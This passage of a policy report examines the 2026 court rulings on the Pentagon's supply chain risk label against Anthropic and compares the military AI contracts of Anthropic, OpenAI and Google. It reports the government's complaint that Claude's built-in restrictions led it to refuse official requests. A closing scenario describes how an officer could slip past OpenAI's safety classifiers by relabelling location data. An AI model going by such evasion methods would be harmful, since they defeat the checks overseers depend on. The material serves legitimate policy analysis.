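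The result depended largely on the word "manipulate" in Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its function. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which the company calls a constitution, and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. Katsas held that building in such limits can count as manipulation even if the developer means well, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

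The majority relied on evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred a use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The judges thought this dispute left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

Both are weaker than they sound. The documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the penalties that Anthropic didn't object to the military use. The majority's inference is still possible, because a company that builds limits into one model could build them into the next, and a commander can't be sure in advance where they will appear.

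Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch" and couldn't alter a model after delivery. Katsas replied that the Pentagon couldn't use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would eventually need new versions, which Anthropic would train. This is a good answer for the long term, since an old model soon falls behind, but a weaker explanation for the urgency, because the Pentagon kept using an old version of Claude for months.

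On less intrusive measures, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. The judges gave him wide discretion, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

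The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that it hadn't caused the exclusion. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favored more regulation of AI.

The court also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could no longer show that the lack of an earlier hearing had harmed it, because it had since made its case and failed. The judges also held that the Constitution allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic afterwards because of the need to act quickly.

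A weakness in this reasoning is that Hegseth was reviewing his own decision, which he had publicly called "final" in February. Before announcing a decision, an official may listen to an objection that he would reject afterward. Hegseth's refusal in June is therefore poor evidence of how he would have responded to the same arguments in February.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". In the statute, the word follows "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" and "extract data". Courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the more specific ones before it, so she concluded that "manipulate" also refers to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions, and she wrote that Congress hadn't aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government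 dislikes.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes the dissent as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. This appears to be an error for "did not". The passages that Bot Mutiny quotes from the dissent clearly argue the opposite, and an argument that Anthropic met the definition would have supported the majority on the main question.

Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would know it had to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a "national security threat" itself. Her concern is reasonable, because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, any of these developers might meet the definition once a refusal affected the government. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary to protect national security, but the majority showed little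 willingness to review such findings closely.

The majority also had a textual argument. Congress used "maliciously" for introducing unwanted functions but not for manipulation. If every item on the list already required a bad motive, the word would add little. Both readings are reasonable, so a larger panel of judges could reasonably take up the meaning of "manipulate."

### Where the rulings conflict

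Only Section 3252 requires an "adversary" in its definition of a supply chain risk, so the two courts don't conflict over the definition. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, the narrower law. Anthropic could be a risk under Section 4713 without qualifying as a saboteur under Section 3252.

The courts do disagree on speech, although they were judging different actions. Lin considered Trump's and Hegseth's posts, including their insults, and penalties that extended to a housing regulator and to private business. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a single exclusion from one department's contracts, and that narrower action looks much more like an ordinary reaction to a failed negotiation.

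But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and both rested largely on Michael's analysis, so it is hard to see how criticism in the press could have been a substantial reason for one and no reason for the other. The courts also described the speech differently. The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon didn't exclude Anthropic for supporting regulation of AI. Lin had found that officials punished the company for publicly criticizing the Pentagon's demand. Both could be true, since an official might not care about a company's views on AI laws and still resent its interviews.

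The two courts also disagree about urgency. Lin found none, but the appeals court found enough to justify acting before hearing from Anthropic. The later exchange of letters under Section 4713 gave the appeals court some basis for calling the omission harmless. However, in *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit had refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The day after that ruling, on 19 August, Anthropic sent the court a new decision, which was probably *Hesai*.

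Finally, the courts differed in how closely they examined the government's reasons. Both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available. Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had considered any such measures and found only stock phrases. The appeals court accepted that a complete break was sensible. Lin's approach fits the statutes better, because an official who only recites the required finding hasn't complied with them. The appeals court was more realistic about the Pentagon's problem, since tracking each contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and expensive.

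Neither court has to follow the other. If the Ninth Circuit later ruled for Anthropic on speech, two appeals courts would disagree over the same events, and the Supreme Court is more likely to take a case when that happens.

### Arguments from outside

Outside groups and individuals can file briefs to advise a court. In the D.C. Circuit, 15 such briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, who wrote in a personal capacity and whose companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. The number of briefs on each side doesn't show who is right on the law.

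In the California case, trade associations for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A group of 38 AI workers argued that the penalties would discourage "professional debate" among the people who best understand how AI could go wrong. Lin used both arguments as evidence that the measures would deter speech.

After the September ruling, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had joined a brief for Anthropic, objected that the court had widened the range of conduct that counts as a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that contractors now face more uncertainty. CCIA's members include technology companies with an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers, but their worry about uncertainty is sound. A company can find out whether it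 has committed sabotage, but it can't easily predict when the Pentagon will object to its product's safety training.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote the only brief for the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review, but said she gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomed the September ruling as confirming that the Pentagon needn't rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with operations.

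These are good arguments for buying from another company, but they don't show that the Pentagon needed a designation to do so. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere, and Lin expressly allowed it. Notice & Comment also pointed out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The main practical reason for going further was to keep Claude out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon, and the appeals court's "clean break" reasoning supports this more persuasively than anything in Michael's memorandum.

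### What is in force and what may change

The Section 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can refuse to contract with Anthropic and stop other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Lin's judgment removed the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The agencies she ruled against can't carry out Trump's order. Civilian agencies may buy Claude again but don't have to.

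On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court (en banc). Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court rulings, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Lin's judgment.

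A majority of the court's active judges must vote for a full rehearing, and appeals courts grant very few. But Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) considers one likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the novel legal question make this petition stronger than most. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

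It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's August judgment. Its April appeal concerned only her temporary order, and a final judgment normally makes such an appeal pointless. Bot Mutiny reports that Wired expected years of appeals in both cases.

If the full court reheard the case and adopted Henderson's reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon would lose its legal basis for the exclusion. Winning only on the notice argument might change little for Anthropic, because in *Hesai* the D.C. Circuit found a procedural error but sent the designation back to the Pentagon without setting it aside.

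## The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI and Google both accepted the clause Anthropic had refused. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, before Anthropic went to court, and published parts of the text the next day. Google signed on 27 April, while the lawsuits were under way. Most of what is publicly known about Google's terms comes from a leak to one news site.

### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

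The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI also listed three red lines: the system may not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's two restrictions.

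The contract's limits are narrower than the red lines. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban applies only where such a requirement exists. The rule on automated decisions has the same limit. In intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional bar on unreasonable searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Executive Order 12333 (a presidential order on intelligence), and several other authorities. The contract also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities", and any domestic law enforcement that the law doesn't already allow the military to do.

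OpenAI's other protections are mostly technical. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI keeps control of what it calls the safety stack, which includes classifiers, programs that flag requests or answers that look like a forbidden use, and it can update them after delivery. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", though OpenAI hasn't explained what they can see or whether they can stop anything. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

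### The wording added on 2 March

The first version protected only "private information", which didn't stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Axios. Amodei had said the law failed to prevent this kind of surveillance.

OpenAI had negotiated the deal between a Wednesday and a Friday, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a comparison of the agreements by the blogger thezvi. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) by the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", Axios reported in *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). He announced new terms on 2 March.

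The first new clause bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data it has bought. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

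These changes were a real improvement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, thought a ban on using commercial data for intelligence would go beyond current law if the Pentagon carried it out in good faith. Excluding intelligence agencies also matters because they buy a lot of this data. However, Jake Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, asked whether OpenAI regards the exclusion as a lasting policy and whether an intelligence agency could simply have another Pentagon office run its requests.

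### OpenAI's claim to protect more than Anthropic did

OpenAI said its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. It argued that other labs had weakened their technical safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, while OpenAI had kept its own safety stack and staff.

OpenAI compared its terms with Anthropic's contract, which it had probably never read. Thezvi reports that OpenAI didn't think antitrust law allowed it to consult Anthropic about terms, and OpenAI qualified the comparison with "based on what we know".

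Still, the claim is partly right, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two bans on Claude Gov. Thezvi describes a stronger system, in which classifiers could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers could monitor queries, but the California court's undisputed account is more reliable. If OpenAI's safety stack works as described, it can detect and block forbidden uses that Anthropic would never have seen.

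But OpenAI's contract forbids less than Anthropic's terms did. Anthropic banned mass surveillance of Americans even where it was legal. OpenAI defined most of its limits using laws and policies that already bind the Pentagon, so breaking the contract would usually mean breaking an existing rule. Tillipman argues that this leaves the Pentagon to interpret the limits, and that OpenAI's agreement with that interpretation "lasts exactly as long as the government's interpretation does not shift".

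OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes this for the sentence on weapons testing, which describes what a Pentagon directive requires without making the directive part of the contract. If Hegseth changed the directive, the range of lawful uses would change with it. But the contract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, and thezvi sees some case for reading that as fixing the version that applies. The years attached to the surveillance laws are weaker evidence, because they are just part of the laws' names.

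Even a frozen directive would offer limited protection. It requires testing to make sure that autonomous systems "perform as intended", but it doesn't prohibit them. OpenAI relied more on the cloud-only rule, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. The rule excludes only weapons that run the model on board, because a model in a data center could still choose targets and send them to a drone over a radio link. Anthropic reportedly thought the rule made no difference, since the military would run such models in the cloud anyway.

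### The dispute over "intentionally" and "surveillance"

Critics of the March wording focused on "intentionally" and "deliberate". EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that the government has long maintained that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally, while targeting foreigners. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were American, the military had location records for nearly a million Americans without "deliberately" tracking any of them.

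The word "surveillance" is also ambiguous. Carson, playing an "evil" Pentagon lawyer, argued that FISA uses it to mean intercepting communications. Searching records the government already owns would then be data analysis, which the clause doesn't mention. "Tracking" and "monitoring" would cover only searches that follow somebody over time, so a single search for who visited a mosque in Tulsa would be allowed. Laperruque notes that the government has used a similar distinction for over a decade to defend searches of Americans' messages in FISA databases.

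Carson's reading is clever but strained, because the second clause expressly covers the "use" of commercially acquired information, which would mean very little if only collection counted as surveillance. A judge might well reject his argument, but a Pentagon lawyer could adopt it without asking a judge, and the office could keep using the model for months before OpenAI could challenge it.

OpenAI's right to end the contract has a similar weakness, because OpenAI can use it only after discovering a violation. Tillipman adds that many federal contracts require a company to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. OpenAI's earlier award, which the February deal appears to update, was an "other transaction" agreement. This more flexible type of agreement falls outside those rules and gives a company only the dispute rights it has negotiated. Termination might not work in practice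 anyway. The Washington Post reported that officials would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

### Whether OpenAI can refuse a lawful request

OpenAI's technical safeguards are the strongest part of its agreement because they can block a use before it happens. They also conflict with the agreement's permission for "all lawful purposes". Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the safeguards blocked a legal use, and the published extracts don't settle it.

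An official who followed Hegseth's January memorandum would object to the block. The General Services Administration has since proposed a clause for civilian contracts that would prohibit AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own discretionary policies. Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep buying them "even if our safety stack annoys them". OpenAI would lose that bargaining power if a competitor offered an equally good model with fewer refusals. Altman expected at least one company, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

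Contract papers released in September show that the Pentagon did want fewer refusals. One document, an update to OpenAI's 2025 agreement, described "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said this was a draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon had removed it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted that within hours and later said the document wasn't final. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

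OpenAI's denial is plausible, and the Pentagon eventually supported it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the released papers is marked as a draft, and OpenAI signed an update with the same number on 6 February. The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all of that section's text, so outsiders can't check what OpenAI promised about refusals on classified networks. A low refusal rate could be harmless, since an intelligence analyst has good reasons to ask about bombs and poisons.

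### Amodei's "safety theater" memo

Hours after OpenAI announced its deal, Amodei wrote a memo to Anthropic's employees calling safeguards like OpenAI's "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* summarizes the memo, which leaked on 4 March. Amodei wrote it before OpenAI added the March wording, so his criticism applies to the weaker version of the contract.

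His technical argument applies to both versions. A model can't determine whether a person will review its answer before a weapon fires. It also can't reliably distinguish records about Americans from records about foreigners, or determine whether a company's customers agreed to share them. A user can get around a refusal by giving the model false information about the data. Classifiers have the same difficulty because they also receive only the text and files the user supplies.

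This is a good reason to expect the safeguards to miss some forbidden uses, particularly by a determined user. They should work better against careless users, since an officer who doesn't know the rules has no reason to disguise a request. Amodei's percentages were a guess, he had a motive to criticize a competitor, and his own company's contract depended even more on the Pentagon's honesty.

Amodei also wrote that late in the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this "very suspicious" because the phrase covered the use Anthropic feared most. Yet within days the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's clause on bought data. Laperruque asked how restrictions the administration had denounced in Anthropic's contract could suddenly become acceptable in OpenAI's.

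The Pentagon probably accepted OpenAI's restrictions but not Anthropic's because the restrictions were different. OpenAI's clause covers only "deliberate" surveillance, the Pentagon is the first to interpret it, and the agreement doesn't cover the agencies that use the most bulk data. Officials may also have trusted Altman more. Amodei blamed politics, pointing out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated heavily to Trump's side while Anthropic hadn't. Distrust and politics could both have played a part, but the difference in wording was large enough to matter without them.

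On 5 March, Amodei apologized for the tone of his memo, which had called OpenAI's staff "gullible", and said that it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views", according to *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026). He didn't withdraw the technical argument. A day earlier, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, had said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", so OpenAI had claimed better protection than Anthropic before settling those terms.

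### Google's classified agreement

Google's agreement extended the use of Gemini from the unclassified portal to classified work. Google signed it on 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and a Pentagon official confirmed the deal. Google said it had amended an existing contract to provide access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

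The Information's *Google Signs Classified AI Deal With Pentagon Amid Employee Opposition* first reported the deal on 28 April. According to its source, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the parties' agreement that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Google gets no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

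The contract isn't public, and some of these terms are better supported than others. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a second source who confirmed the grant of "all lawful use". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) cautioned at the time that this grant rested on one anonymous source and that Google hadn't confirmed any terms. The wording on surveillance and weapons, the lack of a veto and the duty to adjust filters come from The Information's account. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the same three points, but he may have been relying on that account. The Intercept has sued for the contract and was still waiting for it in September, according to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

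If the leaked wording is accurate, Google's limits barely restrict the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said the phrase "not intended for, and should not be used for" has no legal force. The phrase discourages such uses, but the Pentagon wouldn't break the contract by going ahead. OpenAI's March clause uses "shall not", the normal contract language for a binding duty.

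The phrase about human oversight weakens the sentence further. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, noted that "appropriate" oversight doesn't necessarily put a person between the choice of a target and the order to fire. A Pentagon lawyer could also apply the phrase to surveillance and conclude that mass surveillance of Americans is acceptable as long as somebody supervises it, though Google may not have meant that.

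The duty to adjust filters is probably the biggest difference from OpenAI's deal. Bullock told Fortune that Google would have to remove Gemini's safeguards if they blocked something lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). "Help adjust" might mean less than that. Bullock also warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that other provisions could undermine its assurances. On the available evidence, Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI did.

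In February, after an internal ethics review, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The company seems to distinguish between building a weapon and selling a general-purpose model that a customer might use in one. This gives Google's engineers some control over what they build but leaves the Pentagon free to decide how to use Gemini.

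### The employees' letter and Google's answer

On the day Google signed, employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse all classified work with the Pentagon. The letter had about 560 signatures in early reports and soon passed 600. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*.

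They objected to lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the letter, quoted in Quartz (2026), said their concern "extends beyond" those uses. They mainly argued that Google's staff can't find out how the military uses a model on a classified network, so they can't check whether the military respects any limits. They considered refusing all classified work "the only way to guarantee" that Google wouldn't become associated with such harms.

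This argument is consistent, and it would also apply to Anthropic's contract. But a total refusal would rule out the translation, logistics and report reading that make up much classified work, to prevent a few bad uses. The letter left Pichai little to negotiate over, and he may already have decided to sign.

Management replied that Google should stay involved. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, told staff in a memo that working with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). Google also told employees in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* quotes a spokeswoman repeating the company's view that nobody should use AI for domestic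 mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

None of this answered the employees' point that Google couldn't check. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, said management had mainly encouraged staff to trust its leadership and that "it's all left very broad", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that an internal memo on military partnerships didn't explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

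### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract in which Google's AI analyzed drone footage, and several of them resigned. In response, Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise from its public principles in February 2025.

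About a week after the deal, the letter had around a thousand signatures, a quarter of the number collected during the Maven protest. Some employees didn't know the letter or the contract existed. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that organizing had become harder because Google closed many internal mailing lists and an internal social network after that project. She also thought layoffs had weakened workers' position, since companies now hoped AI might replace some of their engineers.

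The work had also changed since Maven, a specific project that the people assigned to it could refuse to work on. Gemini is a general product, so anyone who improves it for students or programmers also improves it for the Pentagon. Engineers who want no part in the military use have to stop working on Gemini altogether, which for many would mean leaving the company.

Google's competitors had also made it easier for Google to accept the terms. In 2018, Google could give up one contract without much risk to the rest of its business. By April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the administration had tried to cut Anthropic off from government customers for refusing them. Google's leaders could reasonably fear the same treatment. They had also signed the contract within hours of receiving the employees' letter, so the employees were asking Google to break a contract, which is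 much harder than declining to renew one.

Turner wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and more than 900 Google employees had publicly backed Anthropic's restrictions earlier in the year. The opposition continued after the signing, when a Google director resigned over the contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In October the BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were preparing to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Losing senior researchers could hurt Google more than a petition, but there is no sign that the resignations have changed the agreement.

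### The three sets of terms

The Anthropic column describes the terms under which the Pentagon used Claude Gov until 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | National security uses within Anthropic's usage policy | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden, even where legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, including deliberate use of bought personal data | "Not intended for" this use, and "should not be used for" it |
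| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Not intended for" this use without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Allowed | Excluded without a new agreement | No reported exclusion |
| Technical safeguards | Training before delivery, with monitoring that couldn't block requests | OpenAI runs and updates its own safety stack | Google must help adjust filters on request |
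| What the company can see | No prompts or risk scores | Something, through its safety stack and cleared staff, but the extent is unclear | Probably very little |
| If the Pentagon crosses a line | Ordinary remedies for breach of contract | OpenAI can end the contract | No veto, and perhaps no breach |
| Source of the terms | Court findings and Anthropic's statements | Extracts that OpenAI published | Mostly press reports from one leak |

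### One request under each contract

To see how the terms differ, suppose an Army headquarters is preparing to send troops to a US city and wants a threat assessment. It has bought three months of phone location records from a data broker. An officer asks the model to work out where each resident lives, works and worships, and whom they regularly meet. The records contain no names, but a phone's owner can usually be identified from the address where the phone is every night.

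The purchase is probably lawful. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government may buy such data and that no law stops it from having AI analyze it. But in 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for some electronic location tracking, and Laperruque notes that the government has never published its reasons for thinking that purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment. No independent court has ruled on whether they do. The discussion below assumes that the Pentagon's lawyers have approved both the purchase and the profiling.

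Anthropic's terms forbid the request. It covers every resident of an American city, so it is hard to deny that this is mass surveillance, and the lawyers' approval makes no difference. But Anthropic saw neither the prompts nor the risk scores, so it couldn't stop the request, and the officer would get the profiles unless Claude refused. Anthropic would find out only if somebody at the Pentagon told it or the story leaked. The restriction's main practical value was that a Pentagon lawyer who read the contract could block the request beforehand.

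OpenAI also has a good ground for refusing. The officer wants to follow Americans' movements through bought data, which fits the ordinary meaning of "deliberate tracking". The search targets the residents, so the Pentagon can't call their data incidental. Carson's "evil" lawyer would reply that analyzing old records isn't surveillance and that a single search isn't tracking, but that argument looks weak when the search covers three months of each person's movements. The exclusion of intelligence agencies doesn't apply, because the request comes from an ordinary Army headquarters.

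OpenAI's classifiers could block the request if they recognized it, which would be easier than with most requests because the coordinates show that the phones are in the United States. The officer could hide the location by first using another program to replace the coordinates with labels such as "home" and "place of worship". The officer could also ask for possible foreign agents in the same records, which would let the Pentagon describe the residents' data as incidental. If the classifiers blocked a request, the Pentagon could complain that OpenAI was refusing a lawful use. OpenAI's cleared staff might know about the argument, but they couldn't tell the public or most of their colleagues.

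Google would have almost no grounds for refusing. The officer would be doing something that the parties agreed the system "should not be used for", but an analyst's review of the profiles might count as appropriate oversight. Gemini itself might refuse because of its training or filters. The Pentagon could then ask Google to adjust them, and Google would have to help.

That request for help might be Google's only clue because, as The Next Web explains, the company can't see queries or answers on a network cut off from its own systems. Google told Reuters that the access includes models "on Google infrastructure", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026), but owning the computers doesn't entitle its staff to read classified prompts. If Gemini answered instead of refusing, probably nobody at Google would ever know. A Pentagon lawyer who disliked the plan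 could still object, but could cite only a sentence about the system's intended use.

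## How the Pentagon's set of AI suppliers changed

In December 2025, the Pentagon had Gemini on its unclassified portal and Claude on its classified cloud. By December 2026, it no longer had Claude, but it had three companies' models on the portal and at least two in classified systems. The Pentagon added the new suppliers to different networks at different times, and it had planned some of the additions before it broke with Anthropic, so Google and OpenAI did not simply replace Anthropic.

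### Signing a deal and switching on a model

News reports about Pentagon AI deals often don't distinguish between when a deal is signed, when it is announced and when staff can use the model. These dates can be months apart because each network needs its own security approval.

ChatGPT took more than six months to reach GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop reported on 9 February that the Pentagon was adding it. In mid-June OpenAI promised it for "early July", according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). It opened to staff on 31 August, about eight weeks late, after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

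Grok was delayed even longer. The December deal had scheduled it for early 2026, but it joined on the same day as ChatGPT, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Like Gemini, both are approved for Impact Level 5. ChatGPT also competes somewhat with Google's Agent Designer, since staff can set up custom versions of ChatGPT for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms.

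In February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) already listed Grok and ChatGPT as available on the military's unclassified systems. That wasn't true of GenAI.mil, though it may have been true of some other system.

Even an available model may do less than its announcement suggested. In September, an official who asked for anonymity told Vincent that it wasn't possible to build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. Agent Designer had been there for six months, so the official either didn't know about it or wanted agents that could reach other programs. The official also paid for Claude at home and estimated that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude. The complaint was mostly about missing connections, not Gemini.

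The table below lists a model as working only where officials have described staff using it. Officials say much less about classified networks, so Gemini and other models may be in use there without public evidence of it.

| Period | Working on GenAI.mil | Working on classified networks | Agreements that became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini | Claude | xAI, for the portal |
| February 2026 | Gemini | Claude | xAI and OpenAI, for classified networks |
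| March and April 2026 | Gemini, with Agent Designer from 10 March | Claude, under orders for its removal | Google, for classified networks |
| May to August 2026 | Gemini, joined by ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August | Claude, as the Pentagon moved its work to other models | Eight companies, for classified networks |
| September 2026 | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | ChatGPT and Grok, with about 10% of the work still to move off Claude | |
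| October to December 2026 | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | ChatGPT and Grok, without Claude | |

### The xAI and OpenAI deals of February

xAI was the first company after Anthropic to sign up a model for classified work. A defense official confirmed the agreement to Axios on 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Nobody knew whether Grok could fully replace Claude, and officials admitted that any replacement would be very difficult.

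xAI also seems to have had fewer reservations about weapons than its competitors. It was the only leading lab bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, apart from a limited OpenAI bid to turn voice commands into digital instructions, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI's bid excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection.

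On 23 February, according to one Axios source, the Pentagon had gone back to OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", but the two sides were "not close to getting a deal". They reached one four days later. The New York Times had reported that Google was closer to a deal than OpenAI, which the defense official disputed. Google took another nine weeks to sign.

### Google's April agreement and the eight companies of 1 May

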